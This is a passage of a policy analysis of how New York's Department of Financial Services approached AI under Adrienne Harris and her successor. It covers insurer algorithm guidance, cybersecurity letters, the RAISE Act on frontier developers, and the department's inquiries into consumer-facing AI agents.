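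DFS has a record of acting on security. Bloomberg Government's *New York Raises Standards for Third-Party Cybersecurity Vendors* reports that DFS brought its first enforcement case under Part 500 in July 2020, over a data breach at a title insurer, and that it said the 2025 guidance drew on lessons from recent examinations and investigations. Harris's remarks on biased vendor models show which excuse DFS would reject, but they do not establish that it has ever penalized a firm for a vendor's algorithm. When she told NCRC about her 117 enforcement actions, she did not say what any of them had been for.

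## Her account of the method in 2025, and what DFS did after she left

Harris explained most of her approach to AI in a few minutes at the NCRC conference on March 26, 2025, and added to it in other talks and interviews that year. At the Brookings Institution two weeks earlier, AI came up only in her closing answer, when Klein asked about her highlights and plans. She said DFS had broken the subject into "manageable pieces" and that there was more to come. AI was also one of several topics at the Global RegTech Summit, where she put cybersecurity and geopolitical risk near the top of her department's list, according to GRIP's *NY DFS's Harris speaks at Global Regtech Summit 2025* (2025). In her 26-minute exit interview, PYMNTS's *Adrienne Harris Reflects on Four Years of Redefining Financial Regulation* (2025), she discussed AI mainly in two answers that also covered cybersecurity.

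### Choosing what to regulate, and when

Harris started from existing law. She told the NCRC audience that DFS had told insurers it "doesn't really matter what technology you're using". If an insurer may not discriminate unfairly with a printed rate table, it may not do so with an algorithm either. DFS could therefore act without a new statute, and a firm could not escape its duties by changing its software.

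The approach works only as far as the old law fits the new product, as Harris recognized in other fields. At Brookings she discussed "buy now, pay later" loans and earned wage access, which lets workers draw their pay before payday. She said existing frameworks were "a good place to start, but not necessarily a good place to finish". Lending law covers part of what these companies do, but some charge through tips or subscriptions, so a regulator may have to add or remove rules. In her 2025 remarks on AI, she stressed only that existing law still applied.

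She also kept each piece of work small. She told NCRC that because AI was "so big", DFS picked particular industries and then particular activities within them. Underwriting and pricing were one "narrow slice", and cybersecurity was another. She said DFS would probably turn to insurers' customer service and claims handling later. It had not done so by December 2025, when Asrow listed the department's AI policy work for state legislators. Asrow did list guidance from 2024, which Harris had left out of her own accounts, on how crypto companies handle customer service and complaints. The guidance explains what DFS expects of those companies if they use AI to deal with customers.

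Harris told PYMNTS that DFS liked to issue guidance once it had "a critical mass of questions" from the firms and others it dealt with. Those asking about AI mostly wanted to know how to defend against attacks that use it and how to use it in their own defenses. The October 2024 guidance answered both questions. The drawback of waiting for questions is that firms are much more likely to ask them than their customers are. Someone whose premium rises because of a vendor's score may not know the score exists. The insurance letter seems to have had a different origin, since Asrow said DFS knew insurers were exploring the technology and decided it was the right time to share its expectations.

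Harris wanted her staff to check the facts before writing a rule. She told the Brookings audience that people had once urged DFS to require certain disclosures in a product's marketing. She had her team read the companies' websites, and they found that most of the companies were already making the disclosures. She said that a rule might still be worthwhile, but that the debate had started from a false premise. This kind of check is harder with AI, because insurers don't publish their pricing models on their websites.

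DFS then sought public comment, "very often" even on its guidance, Harris told NCRC, although this was unusual for a circular letter. She called enforcement "the last resort". In the PYMNTS interview, she said DFS thought of a rule as the beginning of the process, though people tend to think of it as the end, and that day-to-day supervision mattered most.

By that standard, the insurance letter was still at an early stage when Harris left. Asrow testified that staff began drafting a framework for checking insurers' compliance as soon as DFS issued the letter. Examiners use the framework in market conduct examinations, which look at how an insurer treats its policyholders. They use it to learn how much the insurer relies on AI in underwriting and pricing and how it is preparing to follow the letter. If they find that an insurer's AI has led to discrimination, DFS may open an enforcement investigation.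 Seventeen months after the final letter, Asrow said it was "still early in this process" and reported no findings.

Harris's view of the industry helps explain her patience. She told NCRC that there was always some bad behavior, but that most people in finance were trying to move "slowly and carefully" with AI. Asrow likewise said financial firms rarely used AI without a manual process alongside it.

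### Small firms and DFS's own use of AI

PYMNTS also asked where firms were still investing too little in AI and cybersecurity. Harris said security was hard for smaller firms. DFS had originally exempted them from some requirements, including multifactor authentication, but began requiring that one once the technology became cheaper and easier to install. She also thought firms needed to get better at detecting and reporting attacks, because a company can go a long time without noticing a breach. Regulators were still working out how to find patterns in the reports they received and share them quickly.

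Harris told NCRC that DFS was piloting a chatbot, built on a large language model, for visitors to its website. A consumer could ask about a rule in any language and get a plain answer instead of searching the site. She also mentioned a project with the State University of New York that combined mortgage, insurance and weather data to study how climate change affects disadvantaged communities. She did not say how DFS would check the chatbot's answers, which matters because consumers have good reason to believe an answer from a regulator, even if it is wrong.

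### "A little unhappy"

At the end of the PYMNTS interview, Karen Webster, the company's chief executive, asked Harris how she knew when she had struck the right balance, and suggested that perhaps everyone would be complaining. Harris agreed that this was part of it, and said that if everybody was "a little unhappy", DFS had probably ended up in the right place. She added that people should also be able to say, "maybe we don't agree with this, but we see how you got there".

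The condition she added is the stronger half of the test. A regulator who cannot explain a decision to the people who dislike it may not have thought it through, and having to explain it also makes favoritism harder to hide. But the test as a whole measures whether people accept a rule, and they may accept one that does little for consumers.

The insurance letter would probably pass this test. Insurers thought the testing was too burdensome, Consumer Reports wanted more of it, and DFS gave reasons for its choices. All of this would be true even if no insurer had ever found and fixed a biased model. Applicants whom a model treats unfairly have the most at stake, but many never learn of it, so the test does not count their unhappiness.

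The check-cashing rule, one of Harris's favorite examples, had less acceptance from the industry. Check cashers sued over the method DFS used to arrive at it. Harris still counts the rule as a success, based on her figure for the money it saved customers rather than on the industry's reaction.

DFS could collect similar figures on AI, such as how many insurers found a disproportionate effect on a protected class, how many changed their models as a result, and how much the gap then narrowed. The new examinations are the obvious place to gather them. When she left, Harris cited with most pride the $725 million in restitution to consumers. That figure measures a benefit to the public, but restitution compensates people whom firms have already wronged, and she did not connect any of it to AI.

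### Departure and a new job

Governor Hochul announced on September 29, 2025 that Harris would leave in October. In the Fortune article *Top crypto regulator Adrienne Harris steps down*, Schwartz (2025) credited her with winning the grudging respect of many crypto entrepreneurs. He also wrote that DFS's "incremental approach" to new technologies, including AI, "paled in comparison" to the Trump administration's burst of initiatives. "Incremental" is a fair description, and Harris might well accept it, since she chose to address narrow issues. The comparison is less useful for AI, because Schwartz was writing mostly about crypto, where the new administration had upended federal policy. The number of initiatives is also a poor measure of how well any of them protects people.

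Asrow became acting superintendent on October 18, according to Araullo's *Kaitlin Asrow appointed acting superintendent*. Harris told PYMNTS that the department had never had such continuity in a handover.

On October 30, Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) announced that Harris had rejoined the firm as a policy advisor and "of counsel", a title for a senior lawyer who is not a partner. She works with its financial services group, which advises banks, financial technology companies and trade groups on regulation and enforcement. She also planned to return to academic work and sit on boards. She has therefore made her remarks since then while working for a firm that earns fees from the kinds of companies she used to regulate.

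So far those remarks closely match what she said in office. Her main comments on AI are in *How Forward-Thinking Policy Shapes the Future of Financial Innovation*, an episode of "The Architects", a podcast produced by Flourish Ventures and This Week in Fintech. She recorded it in early December 2025. Flourish Ventures invests in financial start-ups, and the conversation was friendly.

Harris said on the podcast that she had used so much guidance in fast-moving fields because DFS could issue it sooner than a regulation and revise it more easily. She then gave her longest account of the dispute over testing insurers' algorithms. She again pointed to the testing at her old company, but this time she also called the insurers' complaint about missing data "well taken" and said DFS had listed some acceptable methods in response.

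This account is more generous to the insurers than her earlier ones, in which she mainly rebutted them. She does not mention DFS's most useful concession on missing data, that insurers need not test for groups they cannot identify or infer. She also said DFS had "required" the tests, which is a strong word for guidance.

Her fellow guest, Jo Ann Barefoot, a former bank regulator who runs the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, was less confident that regulators could keep up. She said the system was not built for rapid change and that regulators would need to use AI to oversee AI. Harris replied that DFS had first needed to get "back to zero" by replacing old software such as Lotus Notes, an email and database program. It had since run many pilots of AI in supervision.

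### What Asrow continued

In her December 2025 testimony, Asrow took much the same position as Harris. Asrow said many of the laws DFS enforces are "technology-agnostic", and compared them to traffic laws, which are the same for manual and automatic cars. She added that new risks might eventually justify requirements written specifically for AI, but that DFS had "not taken that approach to date".

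She did tighten the rules for DFS's own staff, introducing the department's first policy on internal AI use at the end of 2025, as Asrow (2026) told legislators in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*. DFS already had a committee to oversee its use of AI, but the policy came at least nine months after Harris described the chatbot pilot. In 2024 DFS expected insurers to have written AI policies, so it seems slightly awkward that the department took until the end of 2025 to write its own.

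On May 21, 2026, DFS sent firms two letters on cybersecurity. One dealt with frontier models, the most capable AI systems, which DFS said "amplify the potency, scale, and speed" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. DFS urged firms to prepare before such models became more widely available. Its main recommendations, according to Orrick InfoBytes, were to review and update risk assessments, consider replacing outdated systems, and comply fully with Part 500. The other letter suggested steps for any period of heightened threat, whether or not AI was the cause, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026).

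DFS was following Harris's method again. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the frontier letter as a narrower sequel to the October 2024 guidance and notes that neither letter made new rules. But DFS asked for somewhat more than before. Alston & Bird points out that the letters encourage firms to go beyond the minimum controls in Part 500 when risks are high. According to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*, DFS has also told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new model can oblige them to update their risk assessments. A firm that reviews its risks once a year could therefore fall behind if a much stronger model appears between reviews.

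### Power over AI developers

The biggest break with Harris's approach came from the governor and the legislature. On December 19, 2025, three days after Asrow's testimony, Hochul approved the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which regulates the developers of frontier models. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets a new office inside DFS write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have to report critical safety incidents to DFS, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

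Harris had applied general law to financial firms that use AI. The RAISE Act is specifically about AI and applies to the companies that build the models, including those with no financial business. Harris did not propose such a role for DFS in any of her 2025 talks or interviews. In January 2026 Hochul proposed that the department also house a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust to enforce the state's AI regulations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026).

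DFS will share enforcement of the RAISE Act. In November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James created an AI unit that will lead enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* (2026).

### Agentic AI

Harris raised agentic AI early but said little about it. When American Banker asked in October 2024 what concerned her most about AI, she said she had been thinking a lot about systems that can "execute on decisions, and act as an agent", and gave the example of automatically getting a customer a refund. She saw "an amazing set of opportunities" but also risks, which she did not specify. At NCRC five months later, she mentioned agentic AI only in a list of things everybody was talking about.

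Asrow discussed the subject further on June 26, 2026, at the New York Fed's Innovation Conference. Pizzolato (2026), in *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*, reported that she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as firms and customers adopt AI. According to a law firm's summary, Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York's Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*, Asrow acknowledged that regulators are instinctively uncomfortable with transactions that no human actively approves. She said there was no single correct way to deploy agents but many ways to get it wrong, and that DFS would look at whether firms had suitable systems and governance.

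Suppose a woman gives an AI agent her card details and asks it to book a flight to Chicago for under $300. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket for the wrong day, and she disputes the charge. Following its procedures, her bank checks whether she authorized the payment. She authorized the agent to buy a ticket, but not for that day. Saying that existing law applies does not settle who should bear the loss, because the people who designed the dispute process assumed a person would approve each purchase.

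Ashurst Perkins Coie expects DFS to hold the licensed firm responsible, as it does when a vendor's system fails. That works well for Harris's refund example, where the bank chose and deployed the agent, but less well for the flight, where the customer chose the agent and the bank may not know about it. DFS could still act more easily against the bank, because it supervises card issuers and lenders but not merchants. But as the law firm points out, DFS has not proposed any such requirement or settled who is liable.

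In the week before December 7, 2026, DFS issued a request for information on AI agents that deal with consumers. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reports that the request covers uses, benefits and risks; data and training; agents' actions and the controls on them; and cybersecurity. DFS had already found consumers using agents to compare prices, make purchases, cancel subscriptions and manage their money. Financial firms were using them for personalized advice, customer service and some banking and insurance tasks. Asrow said the answers would help DFS develop "clear expectations". PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that DFS also wants to know who pays when an AI assistant recommends a credit card or bank account.

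Asking for information before writing rules is typical of Harris. In her last weeks, DFS had sought information on buy now, pay later loans before drafting a regulation. This time the subject is much broader than her narrow topics. It covers banking, insurance, shopping and financial advice, and the questions are for AI developers as well as financial firms.

Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that federal banking agencies had spent 2026 "putting agentic AI outside their guidance". State attorneys general were urging Congress to do the opposite. New York was more active than the federal agencies, but in early December it was still collecting answers, so a state-chartered bank that wanted to offer its customers an AI agent had to work out for itself how the existing rules applied.
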